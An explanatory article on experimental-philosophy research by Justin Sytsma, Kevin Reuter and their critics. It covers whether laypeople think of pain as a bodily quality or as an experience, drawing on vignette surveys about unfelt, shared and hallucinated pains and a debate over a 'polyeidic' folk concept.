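# Justin Sytsma and Kevin Reuter on the ordinary concept of pain, and what it means when people deny that robots feel pain

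## Two views of what a pain is

The philosophers Justin Sytsma (Victoria University of Wellington) and Kevin Reuter (University of Gothenburg) study what laypeople, meaning people with little or no training in philosophy, take a pain to be. Together and with others, they have run surveys and searched large collections of text. They conclude that most laypeople think of a pain as something in the hurt body part, which can be there even when nobody feels it. Most philosophers and the main professional body of pain scientists think of a pain as an experience.

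The method is called experimental philosophy. Philosophers often support a theory by reporting what "we" would say about an imagined case, usually without asking anyone else. Experimental philosophers ask other people about the case. Reuter told the journalist Simona Ryser in *Talking About Pain* that the aim is to compare theories and technical terms with the everyday understanding of them. Sytsma and Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Pain* describes the most common set-up, in which participants read a short story (a vignette) and answer one or more questions about it.

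### Pain as an experience

Philosophers call a mental state phenomenally conscious when there is "something it is like" to be in it, a phrase from Thomas Nagel. Seeing red and tasting coffee are examples. A person who is asleep still knows her phone number, but there is nothing it is like for her to know it then.

Pain is a favourite example of a phenomenally conscious state. On what Sytsma and Reuter call the standard view, a state counts as a pain because of how it feels to whoever is in it. So a pain exists only while somebody feels it, and anyone who feels a pain has one. In *Unfelt pain*, Reuter and Sytsma (2018) quote Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1785, "Pain, when it is not felt, has no existence." Saul Kripke, whom Murat Aydede quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* entry, argued that appearance and reality cannot differ for pain. Someone to whom it seems exactly as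 if she has a pain does have one, whereas an apple can look red but be green, or exist when nobody sees it.

David Lewis (1983) wrote in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, "To have pain and to feel pain are one and the same." In a footnote, he explained that he meant pain occurring at the time, and allowed that people might also call a lasting condition "pain" even if it only sometimes hurts.

Pain scientists define pain in much the same way. In 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition to "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". The 1979 version, which Sytsma and Reuter's papers quote, ended instead with "or described in terms of such damage". Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, explain that those words seemed to require speech, and the task force wanted a definition that also covered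 newborns, people with severe disabilities and animals. The change doesn't affect the dispute about common sense, because both versions call pain an experience. In its notes, the association also distinguishes pain from nociception, the nervous system's activity in response to a harmful stimulus.

Even critics of the definition's wording tend to keep the word "experience". In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner want to tie pain much more closely to nociception, but their proposal still begins with an unpleasant experience.

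### The paradox of pain

Yet people, including doctors, speak of pains as being in hands and teeth. Aydede compares two sentences: "I feel a sharp pain in the back of my right hand" and "I see a dark discoloration on the back of my right hand". They have the same grammar, and both look like reports of something the speaker perceives in the hand. But a hand cannot contain an experience, because experiences, if they are anywhere, are in the head.

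Aydede thinks the common-sense view is ultimately that a pain is an experience. His test is to imagine a patient who reports discoloration and pain in her hand, and whose doctor then convinces her that nothing is physically wrong with it. She will take back her report of the discoloration, since she must have hallucinated it, but she will still maintain that she felt pain.

Christopher Hill draws a more drastic conclusion, that the ordinary concept of pain is incoherent, rather like that of a round square. In *Ouch! The paradox of pain* (2012), he finds it remarkable that people tie the appearance of a bodily sensation so tightly to the sensation itself, when they keep the two apart for almost everything else. Byrne's *Hmm… Hill on the paradox of pain* (2011) sets out the two principles behind this: if someone is in pain, it seems to them that they are, and if it seems to someone that they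 are in pain, they are. Perception does not normally work like that, since there are tomatoes that nobody sees and people can hallucinate tomatoes. So if people perceive pains in their feet, there should also be unperceived and hallucinated pains, but Hill's principles rule out both. Hill would replace the ordinary concept with three, for the disturbance in the body, the experience of it, and the emotional response. Aydede sees only a tension between two ways of thinking and prefers to speak of a "puzzle".

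Alex Byrne thinks the ordinary way of talking about pain is coherent. He argues that to be in pain is just to have an experience of pain, in the way that a person can feel hot without being hot. Someone who says "There is a pain in my foot" is instead talking about a disturbance in the foot. On this reading, Hill's two principles are true but trivial, and they do not conflict with perceiving pains in feet. Byrne grants that people are inclined to think nobody could have a pain in the foot without feeling it, but he considers this a mistake that needs explaining. Michelle Liu, in *Pain, paradox and polysemy* (2021), likewise dissolves the paradox by giving pain words two related senses.

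Reuter and Sytsma doubt that most people are inclined toward the standard view. If laypeople never held that view, it cannot conflict with their talk of pains in hands and teeth, so the paradox does not arise.

### Pains in the body, and unnoticed pains in the mind

On the bodily view, everyday sentences about pain mean what they seem to mean, so a pain is a quality of a disturbed body part, which its owner usually perceives but may not. Pain is in this respect like colour. Most people think that a tomato stays red in a dark cupboard, because the redness belongs to the tomato whether or not anyone sees it.

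On the bodily view, the stinging quality that a person attends to is itself in the hand, and the mind only perceives it. There is no further, real pain in the mind. Reuter and Sytsma explicitly set aside a weaker reading, on which people might loosely call a burn "the pain" but the real pain is the experience the burn causes.

On this view, pain is a quality that damaged tissue can have. It is distinct from the injury itself, such as a burn, which a doctor can photograph. Someone who thinks this way may doubt that some damaged parts, such as a robot's metal hand, can have this quality.

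A pain could also be unfelt and still be a mental state. David Armstrong argued in 1963 that a mental state is distinct from a person's awareness of it, so the state could exist without the awareness. If such a state were otherwise just like a felt pain, he saw every reason to call it a pain too. He was recommending a way to use the word, not reporting how people already use it. Peter Carruthers, who is sympathetic to this family of theories, concedes that ordinary people have little use for the idea of an unfelt pain.

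William Lycan thinks a person can have a pain without feeling it. He cites John Grisham's novel *The Firm*, in which a man jogs down some escalators, every step painful, without feeling the pain. For Lycan, the unfelt pain is a representation, a state of the man's mind that registers damage in his body. The man feels it only when a further process of inner monitoring detects that representation. Lycan thinks people use "pain" sometimes for the representation alone and sometimes for the representation together with the monitoring, so what seems obvious to one person seems contradictory to another. Reuter and Sytsma suggest a simpler reading of the passage, that Grisham may just have been thinking of a pain in the leg.

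### One burned hand, three answers

A woman burns her hand badly at work. At the hospital she takes a painkiller, and it works completely. When the doctor presses the hand, she tells him it doesn't hurt. By the next morning the drug has worn off, and the same pressure makes her shout.

Was there a pain while the drug was working? On the standard view there was none, so there is nothing to locate and nothing that anybody failed to feel. The drug killed the pain, as painkillers are meant to. On the bodily view the pain was in her hand the whole time and nobody felt it. The drug cut her off from it, much as a blindfold cuts a person off from the colour of a wall. (A drug that soothed the burned tissue itself would be another matter, since it might remove the pain and not just the feeling of it.)

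On Armstrong's or Lycan's view, the answer depends on how the drug worked. If it stopped the signals before they reached her brain, no mental state registered the burn and there was no pain. If the signals arrived and the drug only kept her from noticing them, she had a pain, and it was in her mind, but she did not feel it.

Aydede uses almost the same case to support the standard view. He imagines John, who has an agonising pain in his thigh and takes "absolutely effective painkillers". Aydede finds it "intuitively incorrect" that John would still have pain. When Reuter and Sytsma put such a case to laypeople, most disagreed with him.

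The two views also differ on two other kinds of case. A shared pain would be a single pain that two people feel. Michael Tye, whom Sytsma and Reuter quote, imagines a bee stinging conjoined twins at the hip where their bodies meet, and he thinks it intuitive that there are two pains, one for each twin. In a pain hallucination, someone would seem to feel a pain when there was none.

| | Shared pains | Unfelt pains | Pain hallucinations |
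|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Impossible: two people have two experiences, so two pains | Impossible | Impossible: whoever seems to feel a pain has one |
| Unconscious-mental-state view (Armstrong, Lycan) | Impossible: two minds have two states | Possible | Possible, if inner awareness can misfire |
| Bodily view | Possible, if two people share a body part | Possible | Possible, for instance a pain "in" a missing limb |

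Armstrong and Lycan discuss unfelt pains in the passages that Reuter and Sytsma quote. The table's entry for hallucinations follows only if Armstrong's distinction between a state and the awareness of it allows awareness without a pain, as well as a pain without awareness. If laypeople accept unfelt pains, that is evidence against their holding the standard view, but Reuter and Sytsma acknowledge that it doesn't show whether they hold the bodily view or Armstrong's. Shared pains are a better test of that, because anyone who thinks pains are in the mind has to say that each twin has a separate pain.

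### What people think, and what is true

Laypeople could be wrong about pain, as many people once were in thinking that whales were fish. Finding out what concept of pain people have therefore doesn't settle what pain is, and Reuter and Sytsma say that nothing guarantees the common concept is the right one.

Defenders of the standard view have relied on the ordinary concept of pain. Lewis wrote that pain is a feeling and added, "Surely that is uncontroversial." Aydede calls it a seeming truism that pain is a subjective experience. Hill asked people about an injured soldier who has a severe pain that never reaches consciousness because the mechanisms of attention in his brain are malfunctioning, and they all tended to dismiss the idea as absurd. Reuter and Sytsma ask who these people were, how many Hill asked, and how he put the question. If a more careful survey finds that people accept the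 idea of unfelt pain, the standard view loses what they take to be its main support.

Joseph Levine supports the view that there are no unfelt pains by appealing to the experience of pain itself. When someone attends to a toothache, he writes, the quality that fills their awareness does not seem like something a tooth could have without its owner noticing. Reuter and Sytsma answer that if experience taught this so clearly, people who have had toothaches should have a concept of pain that rules out unfelt pains. They add that a toothache feels as if it is in the tooth. This is a fair reply, though people can be poor judges of their own experience. A philosopher who trusts Levine's description could keep the view even if surveys went against it, but could not then claim that everyone shares it.

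The bodily view also has problems as a theory of what pain is. In *What Is a Pain in a Body Part?*, Aydede describes a man whose toe hurts because of a compressed nerve in his lower back, though nothing is wrong with the toe. Aydede holds that the pain is still in the toe, and that a doctor who knew the cause would agree. If so, a pain in a toe cannot be a quality of a disturbance there. A defender of the bodily view might reply that the pain is in the man's back and he feels it in the wrong place. But Aydede's argument rests partly on what people would still say once they knew about the nerve, and researchers could ask them that too.

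### How experts and laypeople came apart

If laypeople do think of pains as bodily, experts must have adopted a different view at some point. In *The History of the Concept of Pain*, Goldberg, Reuter and Sytsma (2022) argue that for long periods Western physicians thought of pains as qualities of bodily states, as laypeople tend to now. Physicians began to think of pain as an experience relatively late, along with the arrival of new diagnostic tools.

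Reuter told Ryser that from antiquity until the nineteenth century, physicians traced pain to an imbalance of the four humours (blood, phlegm, black bile and yellow bile) and treated it with opposites, such as cold for an inflammation. In his account, modern pathology then replaced this theory, and as doctors became able to see more of what happened inside the body, they came to expect a pain to have a definite cause in a definite place. When they found no wound, and later nothing on an X-ray, they concluded that the pain must be in the patient's mind.

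Other historians support parts of this. Scullin's dissertation *Hippocratic Pain* concludes that the Hippocratic authors thought pain was objective and always had a material cause. Djordjevic's *When, How, and Why Did "Pain" Become Subjective?* (2023) looks for the origins of modern talk of "subjective" pain in the work of Henry Beecher, a twentieth-century anaesthetist.

The story fits the doctors better than the philosophers, since Reid had already ruled out unfelt pains in 1785. The evidence from the humours is also incomplete, because a physician could believe that every pain has a bodily cause, such as yellow bile, and still think the pain itself is an experience rather than something in the body.

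Goldberg and colleagues conclude that the IASP definition is partly stipulative, because it gives the word a meaning that does not match how laypeople most often think of pain. They suggest that pain scientists either admit this or amend the definition to mention both the bodily and the experiential conception. Reuter sees a practical risk in the mismatch. A patient and a doctor may mean different things by "pain", and he told Ryser that such misunderstandings can in the worst case lead to a wrong diagnosis or the wrong drug. Aydede thinks that everyone moves between the two ways of talking without confusion, and knows of no problems this has caused in research or in the clinic.

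## What people say about shared, unfelt and hallucinated pains

In *Dennett's Theory of the Folk Theory of Consciousness*, Sytsma (2010) reported six studies of what laypeople think about colours and pains. In one, he described the standard view and the bodily view to participants, then asked what they thought pains were. Most denied that pains are mental and placed them in the body. Most also thought that there is still pain in a badly injured leg even when the injured person is unaware of the pain.

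But people who have just read a summary of two theories may pick the one that sounds better. In most of the later studies, participants instead read a story that mentions no theory, then say how many pains there are in it or whether there is a pain at all.

### Shared pains

In Tye's example, a bee stings conjoined twins, and he counts two pains. Sytsma told students about twins who share the lower half of their body and stub a shared toe. He asked whether the twins felt one pain or two, on a scale from 1 ("clearly same pain") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly different pains"). The average was 3.29, so the students leaned slightly towards a single pain. When Sytsma and Reuter gave people online a similar story and made them choose between the two answers, 217 of 317 (68.5%) said the twins felt one and the same pain.

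Some of the 217 may have meant only that the twins' pains felt alike. People also call two things "the same" when they are only alike, as when two guests at a party wear the same dress. David Papineau, whom Reuter and Sytsma cite, says that when a pain seems to come back, the person has the same type of pain again, not the very same pain.

Another of Sytsma and Reuter's stories avoids this problem. Johnny and Tommy, who are also conjoined, drop a heavy weight on their shared left foot. At the hospital, a nurse who knows nothing about conjoined twins gives only Johnny a painkiller. When the doctor presses the foot ten minutes later, Tommy shouts "Ouch!" but Johnny says it doesn't hurt. Participants could say either that there was a pain in the foot, which Tommy felt and the pill kept Johnny from feeling, or that there was no pain in the foot, which only caused Tommy to feel pain. Of 300 people,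 251 (83.7%) said there was a pain in the foot.

Sytsma and Reuter count this as a case of unfelt pain, but strictly speaking it isn't one, because Tommy feels the pain. Someone who holds the standard view can agree that Tommy has a pain that Johnny does not feel, but they cannot accept that the pain is in the foot.

So the story mainly tests where people locate the pain, and their answers varied with the wording. When the answer said that there "actually" is a pain in the foot, 110 of 131 people (84.0%) still chose it. When it said that the pain is "literally" in the foot, 109 of 166 (65.7%) did. Some of the earlier participants had probably been speaking loosely, but most people still chose the literal answer.

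### Unfelt pains

Reuter and Sytsma ran 17 studies with over 1,600 native English speakers to test Aydede's and Hill's claim that common sense rules out unfelt pains. Most participants came through a website that offers a free personality test.

In one of their stories, soldiers with serious injuries often carry on as normal and say that they feel no pain. They report severe pain, and behave like people who have it, only after the battle. Greg, a soldier, has a bullet wound through his left leg. A field medic examines him straight away, and Greg says that he feels no pain, despite the horrible injury. He dies soon afterwards on the way out of the battlefield. Participants decide whether, during the examination, Greg "had a pain but didn't feel it" or "had no pain".

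The table gives the results for Greg and for the other stories in which people had to choose between two answers.

| Story | People asked | Said there was an unfelt pain |
|---|---|---|
| Injured patient absorbed in a film, book or conversation | 31 | 90.3% |
| Burned hand and painkiller, first wording | 67 | 67.2% |
| Burned hand and painkiller, second wording | 88 | 62.5% |
| Burned hand and painkiller, third wording | 156 | 70.5% |
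| George Orwell's account of his own wound | 47 | 83.0% |
| Soldiers who feel pain only after the battle | 57 | 70.2% |
| Greg, who dies before he feels any | 97 | 67.0% |
| Greg again, with people from another website | 106 | 63.2% |

In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter writes that about two-thirds of people reject the standard view in nearly all of these studies. The remaining third side with Aydede and Hill, which is a large minority for a view that is supposed to be alien to common sense.

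The story of the absorbed patient goes back to two studies Sytsma ran in classrooms in 2010. In one version the patient was "distracted from" a pain, and 41 of 49 students leaned towards saying the pain was still there. But a person can only be distracted from something that exists, so the phrase may have led students to that answer. When Sytsma removed it, 30 of 41 students still leaned the same way. Sytsma points out in *Pain Judgments and T-Tests* that this doesn't show the phrase had no effect, because with so few students he had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect.

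In the painkiller story, about a woman with a burned hand, Reuter and Sytsma asked participants whether there was a pain in her injured hand when the doctor first pressed it, "even though she didn't feel it". They worried that "it" implied there was already a pain for her to feel, so they changed the words to "didn't feel pain" and then to "didn't feel any pain". Each time, a clear majority said there was a pain. When they let people answer on a 7-point scale, where 7 meant total agreement that the pain was there, the average was 5.24.

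For the soldier case, Reuter and Sytsma began with a passage in which Orwell describes how a sniper shot him in the Spanish Civil War. He felt no pain in his broken right arm until it "came to life and began hurting damnably". When people had to choose between two answers, 83.0% said that there had been a pain before that. On a scale that allowed them to be unsure, 59.5% leaned that way. Because the passage is long and mentions pain often, Reuter and Sytsma also wrote the short version about soldiers in general. For that version, 80.0% leaned towards an unfelt pain on the scale.

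Hill's case depends on a fault in the soldier's brain, whereas Reuter and Sytsma's stories don't mention the brain. Their participants clearly don't think that a soldier who feels no pain must have none, but they might still have found Hill's scenario absurd.

Greg's story addresses a different objection. People may assume out of habit that a pain felt in the evening and again in the morning lasted through the night, just as they assume that a chair stays in a room when they leave it. They might do this even if they would otherwise deny that pains can go unfelt. Greg never feels a pain, so this habit can't explain why two-thirds of people still said that he had one.

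Reuter and Sytsma do not claim that people find such pains typical, and they expect many to resist the idea of a pain that is never felt.

Reuter and Sytsma found less support for unfelt pains when they asked about pain in general. They asked 204 people whether "all", "most", "some" or "no" pains are felt, and 46.1% chose "all", the most common answer. Reuter and Sytsma suspect that many took it to mean that every pain is felt at some time, just as "all chefs cook" is true even while some chefs are asleep. So they asked another group how much of the time people feel a pain when they have one, and only 8.5% said all of the time.

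That question is also ambiguous. Someone with a bad back may say she has had a pain for weeks, though she feels it only when she bends. Lewis was willing to call this lasting condition "pain", and a defender of the standard view can allow for it. The defender can account for another result in the same way: 92.2% of 51 people thought a person could have a pain without feeling it "for a period of time", and 88.2% said they had had one themselves.

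When Reuter and Sytsma dropped the words about time and asked whether it is possible to have a pain that is not felt, 39 of 64 people (60.9%) said yes. These participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, but that probably doesn't explain the fall, since people there and on the personality website gave similar answers about Greg's story. The result is also weak evidence that a majority of the public accepts unfelt pains. If the public were evenly split, at least 39 people in a sample of 64 would say yes about one time in twenty.

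### What an unfelt pain could be

All of this fits both Armstrong's view and the bodily view. A participant who says that Greg had a pain may think that the pain was in his leg, or that it was in his mind and he didn't notice it.

Reuter and Sytsma prefer the bodily view for several reasons. If the pain is in the burned hand, the remaining burn is a sign that the pain continues, whereas the woman has no such sign that an unnoticed mental state is continuing. They also think that the inner monitoring in theories like Lycan's is too complicated for common sense. But people can have the idea of an unnoticed mental state without a theory of how it works. Many would say that a man can be jealous without realising it, though few could explain how.

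Reuter and Sytsma also point out that people who read the story about Sally agreed there was a pain "in Sally's injured hand". If these people thought of pains as mental, they should have hesitated to agree. However, the question itself put the pain in the hand, so anyone who wanted to say that Sally had an unfelt pain also had to accept its location. People's answers about the conjoined twins are better evidence, and so are studies that let people choose where a pain is.

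### Pains felt in the wrong place

Doctors call a pain "referred" when a patient feels it somewhere other than the site of the damage. In *Where is your pain?*, Kim, Poth and colleagues told 190 Americans and 196 South Koreans about Jack, who has a dull pain in his left arm. His doctor finds a liver infection and nothing wrong with the arm. Participants could answer that the pain was in his liver, in his arm, in his mind, or nowhere, or they could reject all four answers.

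| | Americans | South Koreans |
|---|---|---|
| In the liver or the arm | 77.4% | 81.6% |
| In the mind | 4.2% | 5.6% |

Kim and colleagues chose South Korea because they thought culture might make a difference there. Some Korean women, for instance, suffer from hwa-byung, an illness in which suppressed anger appears as chest pain. But respondents in the two countries hardly differed on whether the pain was in the body. In a second study, 93 Americans rated each location separately: 81.7% agreed with at least one bodily location, and 10.8% agreed that the pain was in Jack's mind. Only eight people agreed with both.

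This is the most direct evidence that people put pains in the body, although "in Jack's mind" may have sounded to some like "imaginary". It less clearly shows that they think of pain as a quality of damaged tissue. Americans chose the liver only slightly more often than the arm, and those who chose the arm put the pain in a body part they had just read was healthy, much as Aydede does with the man whose toe hurts because of a nerve in his back. The bodily view is a much better fit for the people who chose the liver. Among South Koreans, they outnumbered those who chose the arm by more than two to one.

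Kim and colleagues also asked about a man who hears a siren on his left when the ambulance is on his right. Americans were over seven times as likely to say that the sound was on the right as on the left. So when people judge location, they give much more weight to where a pain seems to be than to where a sound seems to be.

If pains are in body parts, it may also matter what the parts are made of. Sytsma describes a study he ran with Melissa Snater (2023) about scientists who make a copy of a person. Some participants read that the copy was a physical duplicate and others that it was an android. They rated 25 statements about what the copy could think, feel or do. Only three differences remained after a correction for the number of comparisons. One was that people were more willing to say that the physical duplicate would feel pain when injured. Sytsma had predicted this from the bodily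 view. But an android presumably has an artificial brain as well as an artificial body, so someone who thinks that pains are in the mind could give the same answers.

### Hallucinated pains

Hilary Putnam, like Kripke, held that seeming to have a pain is enough for having one, so nobody can hallucinate a pain. Ned Block says that people do not acknowledge such hallucinations before they take up philosophy. Reuter, Phillips and Sytsma tested this in *Hallucinating Pain* (2014) with a story about Jenny, who takes an antidepressant. Later, as she is walking, it suddenly feels to her as if there is a pain in her ankle. 65% of participants said it was possible that she had merely hallucinated the pain.

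Some of them may have meant that Jenny had a real pain with no physical cause. Sytsma and Reuter later asked people how far they agreed that someone could hallucinate a throbbing pain, and 74 of 110 (67.3%) agreed. They then gave another group a definition first, explaining that a person who hallucinates a voice does not actually hear one. This time 51 of 103 (49.5%) agreed, 29 disagreed and the rest were neutral. Sytsma and Reuter think the definition may have confused people. It may also have ruled out what some people had in mind.

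But both groups also rated whether someone could hallucinate a pink elephant, and on average they agreed slightly less than they did about hallucinating pain. Hardly anyone can think it impossible to hallucinate a pink elephant, so we can probably learn little about pain in particular from the lukewarm scores.

Reuter and colleagues also asked about illusions, in which a pain exists but differs from how it feels. 83.3% thought a pain could feel less intense than it really is, and 70.6% thought a pain could feel as if it were in the ankle when it was really in the foot. The answer about intensity is harder to reconcile with the standard view that a pain is exactly as intense as it feels.

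### Having a pain and feeling one

Survey questions can influence people's answers, so Reuter also looked at what people write outside surveys. People tend to say that a shirt "is" blue when they see it clearly, and that it "looks" blue when the light is bad. He reasoned that if people distinguish between a pain and feeling it, they should likewise say that they "have" a strong pain and "feel" a weak one. On the standard view, the two phrases should be interchangeable.

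In *Distinguishing the Appearance from the Reality of Pain* (2011), Reuter compared the number of search-engine hits for phrases such as "I have a severe pain" and "I feel a severe pain", using four adjectives for strong pains and four for weak ones. People wrote "have" three to four times as often as "feel" for strong pains, but wrote "feel" slightly more often for weak ones.

Sytsma and Reuter repeated the search in German to check that the pattern was not just a quirk of English. In first-person sentences, "feel" made up 70% of the hits for a small pain (*klein*) and 19% for a big one (*groß*). But the pattern reversed with another pair of adjectives. "Feel" made up 31% of the hits for slight pains (*leicht*) and 38% for strong ones (*stark*), and *leicht* was by far the most common adjective for weak pains. German is also closely related to English, so the results could still reflect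 a shared habit of speech.

Even a consistent pattern would have another explanation. Someone with a faint sensation may choose the more cautious word because she is unsure whether it is a pain or mere discomfort. She can have this doubt and still believe that if the sensation is a pain, it exists only because she feels it.

Reuter has also argued, from research on child development, that the standard view does not fit how children come to understand pain. Children talk about pain early and often. In Childes, a database of conversations with children and adolescents, he found 4,348 uses of "hurt" by children but only one use of "conscious" or a related word, by a nine-year-old reading a story about a sick rabbit. This shows that children can talk about pain without a word for consciousness, but not that they think of pain as bodily, since they also say "angry" without a word for consciousness.

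Kim and colleagues suggest how people might develop a bodily concept of pain. Children feel pains in their knees and stomachs, and adults teach them to say that the pains are there. This would help explain why laypeople hold the bodily view, if they do. But philosophers who hold the standard view learned to talk about pain in the same way.

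## The case that people think of pain in both ways

Many of Sytsma and Reuter's participants treated a pain as something in the body, but they might still think of pain as an experience at other times. In *Is the folk concept of pain polyeidic?*, Borg, Harrison and colleagues (2020) argue that laypeople think of pain in both ways, depending on the situation, and raise six objections to the claim that the ordinary concept of pain is simply bodily.

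### The participants and their pains

Sytsma's 2010 study of conjoined twins had only 35 participants, and many people in the early studies were students. Others came from the personality-test website, which may attract an unusual group. Borg and colleagues admit that complaining about sample size is "something of a cheap point". The later studies were much larger, and two of Sytsma's main results have been replicated with new participants. In *Is Pain “All in your Mind”?* (2021), Salomons, Harrison and colleagues, including Borg, gave four of Sytsma's stories to 96 people from Mechanical Turk. On a scale from 1 (most bodily) to 7 (most mental), the average was 3.04 for the conjoined twins and 3.21 for the patient absorbed in a film or book, both on the bodily side. The version that first describes two philosophical theories of pain produced no lean either way (3.98).

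Borg and colleagues also find it implausible that laypeople and doctors have entirely different concepts of pain, since they would then talk past each other. But Reuter thinks they sometimes do talk past each other.

The early stories all involve acute pain, such as the pain of a stubbed toe. Chronic pain can outlast an injury, and in fibromyalgia it may move around or spread through the whole body. Borg and colleagues wonder whether people who live with such pain would tie it so closely to a body part. A defender of the bodily view can reply that a moving pain is still somewhere at each moment, like a spreading rash. Borg and colleagues then ask what makes it the same pain after it has moved, if not its location or how it feels.

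In *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power*, Borg, Fisher and colleagues (2021) later asked 69 people to rate their agreement with 60 statements about pain from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). People leaned towards agreeing that a pain can move from the shoulder to the back and still be the same pain (4.61). They tended to disagree that Bob, whose doctor has run every test and found nothing wrong with his back, is probably mistaken about having pain (3.13). But the participants weren't chosen for having chronic pain, so we can't infer from the results how such patients think.

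### The questions

In some studies, Sytsma and his colleagues asked whether a pain was "in the mind". Borg and colleagues suspect that many people understand this as asking whether the pain is imaginary. Patients with chronic pain often hope doctors will find a physical cause, because it would prove they are not faking it. The phrase is also odd for states that are clearly mental. It is hard to know what people would say if asked whether John's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is "in his mind".

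This is a good objection to those questions, but the stories about shared and unfelt pains don't depend on the phrase. In the 60-statement study, people leaned towards agreeing that "Pain is a property of the mind" (4.55). The same people agreed slightly more that when someone has a pain in their finger, the pain exists in the finger (4.86).

Borg and colleagues also point out that many of Sytsma's averages were close to 4 on a 7-point scale, where 4 meant "not sure". The average for the conjoined twins was 3.29. In a comparison story, two ordinary students tie their legs together for a race and hit a rock. Two people have hurt two legs, so on the bodily view there are obviously two pains, but the average was only 5.4.

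An average near the middle can also come from people who are sure of their answers but disagree with each other. When Salomons and colleagues repeated the twin story without the "not sure" label, the standard deviation was about two points, a wide spread on a 7-point scale. So people probably disagreed more than they hesitated. This helps Sytsma answer the objection that nobody had a firm view, but it doesn't help him show that everyone has the same concept. In the race story, some people may have called the students' pains "the same" because the pains felt alike.

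### What the results could show

Even perfect surveys about unfelt pain might not rule out the view that pain is a mental state, because people accept that some mental states go unnoticed. Borg and colleagues give the example of jealousy that only a therapist uncovers. Sytsma and Reuter concede this about their results on unfelt pain, so people's answers about shared pains and the location of pain are stronger evidence against the mental view.

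Borg and colleagues' main objection is that if people give bodily answers to some stories, this shows only that their concept of pain is at least partly bodily. For the concept to be entirely bodily, fair questions must never bring out mental answers, so Borg and colleagues wrote stories to see whether people would give any.

### Two pairs of twins

In their pilot study, participants read a story about conjoined twins, Adam and Zed, who kick a rock with their shared leg. Adam says it hurts and Zed insists it doesn't, though both agree that the leg has a scrape. Participants rated the statements "Adam has pain" and "Zed has pain" from 1 (clearly agree) to 7 (clearly disagree). The average for Zed was 5.70, so people generally denied that he had pain. When Salomons and colleagues used the same story in a study of 82 people, the average was 6.41.

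When given Sytsma and Reuter's nearly identical story, most people said there was a pain in the twins' injured foot that Tommy felt but Johnny, because of a painkiller, did not.

A person could consistently give both answers. Borg and colleagues didn't ask whether there was a pain in Adam and Zed's leg, and Sytsma and Reuter didn't ask whether Johnny had pain. Someone might think that there is a pain in the leg, that Adam feels it, and that Zed "has no pain" in the sense that nothing hurts him.

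But this explanation is awkward for Sytsma and Reuter. On the bodily view, a pain belongs to a leg much as a scrape does, and nobody would deny that Zed has a scrape. Sytsma and Reuter also took "had a pain but didn't feel it" at face value when people said it of Greg, the wounded soldier. In his search-engine study, Reuter assumed that people use "have" for the pain itself and "feel" for how it seems. The two could reply that "has pain", without the article, describes how a person is doing, while "has a pain" refers to something in the body. That is plausible, but neither twin study tests it.

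Some of the 60 statements support the view that people think of pain in both ways. In one, the twins Melinda and Mary-Lou stub a toe on their shared foot. Melinda says "ouch" and Mary-Lou doesn't seem to notice. People were close to evenly balanced on whether both twins have pain (3.80, where 7 is strong agreement). They were much firmer about Zed, perhaps because he insists that it doesn't hurt, whereas Mary-Lou may be distracted.

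In another, Melinda says that there is a pain in their injured leg and Mary-Lou says that there is no pain. On the bodily view, one of them must be wrong, but people tended to disagree (3.17). So talk of a pain "in the leg" is not enough to get people to answer as the bodily view predicts. Perhaps people took Mary-Lou to mean only that she felt nothing.

The painkiller probably matters too, because it explains how Johnny could miss a pain that is there, and Zed's story includes no such explanation. I suspect the wording accounts for part of the difference between the two studies and the story for the rest, but someone would have to ask both questions about both pairs of twins to find out.

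A defender of the standard view can accept people's answers about Zed, but has to treat their answers about Johnny's foot as loose talk. That is hard to defend, because a majority still chose the bodily answer when it located the pain "literally" in the foot. If people think of pain in both ways, both sets of answers can reflect what they actually think. But Borg and colleagues expect people to think in the bodily way when a situation draws attention to damage, and people gave mental answers about Zed even though he and Adam inspect the damage and agree that it is there.

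### Eight stories that bring out mental answers

Salomons and colleagues gave their 82 participants eight stories in which pain or injury occurs without the other. Half of the participants rated negative versions of the statements, so a habit of agreeing can't explain the results. In the table, 7 is the answer that most strongly treats pain as mental.

| Story | Statement | Average |
|---|---|---|
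| Bill says his stomach hurts badly, but doctors find no damage | Bill is in pain | 5.04 |
| A surgeon stimulates patients' brains and they report pain | The patient has pain | 5.07 |
| Maya, a skater, injures her wrist and it never hurts | Maya had pain from this injury | 5.84 |
| People with congenital insensitivity to pain injure themselves | Patients have pain | 5.50 |
| Adam's leg hurts him, but Zed, who shares it, says it doesn't hurt | Zed has pain | 6.41 |
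| Jill, a soldier, breaks a toe and says it doesn't hurt | Jill had pain | 5.69 |
| Mild shocks to the skull make patients feel pain in the left hand | They have pain in their left hand | 5.71 |
| The same pin, pressed equally hard, hurts only some people | All patients had pain | 6.01 |

Some of these count less than others against the bodily view. Bill's doctors may have missed something, and the same pin might disturb one person's arm more than another's.

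Jill's story resembles Greg's, yet about two-thirds of participants said that Greg had a pain. They could say that he had one "but didn't feel it", whereas participants who read about Jill had to accept or reject "Jill had pain" by itself, which sounds as if the toe hurt. Salomons and colleagues anticipated this problem and asked separately whether Maya and the people with congenital insensitivity were aware of pain. Participants still denied that Maya and the others had any pain, which is harder for the bodily view to explain.

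The responses about the shocks to the skull fit neither view well. People agreed that the patients had pain in their left hands, although nothing had happened to the hands. The bodily view implies that the patients hallucinated a pain, while the standard view implies that they had a real pain, but not in the hand.

Another 108 people read three of these stories and three of Sytsma's. Their answers to the new stories were closer to the middle than earlier readers' answers, though still on the mental side, while their answers to Sytsma's stories were not significantly different. Salomons and colleagues think this is probably because the mental answers had been further from the middle. Since the same people leaned one way on some stories and the other way on others, at least some of them probably changed how they were thinking about pain.

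### One concept with many strands

Borg and colleagues call the ordinary concept of pain "polyeidic", meaning that it contains many ideas. One concerns the degree to which pain is bodily or mental. Others concern whether pains are private, whether people must be conscious of them, whether they are always unpleasant, and whether they serve a purpose. Everyone has a tacit position on each, which can change with the situation.

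Borg and colleagues tentatively favour a single scale from "entirely bodily" to "entirely experiential". On this view, a person can think of pain as bodily at one time and mental at another, but never as fully both at once, which would explain why nobody notices a paradox. Aydede thinks people comfortably hold both ideas at once. Salomons and colleagues acknowledge that their scale could not detect this, because a more bodily answer is automatically a less mental one.

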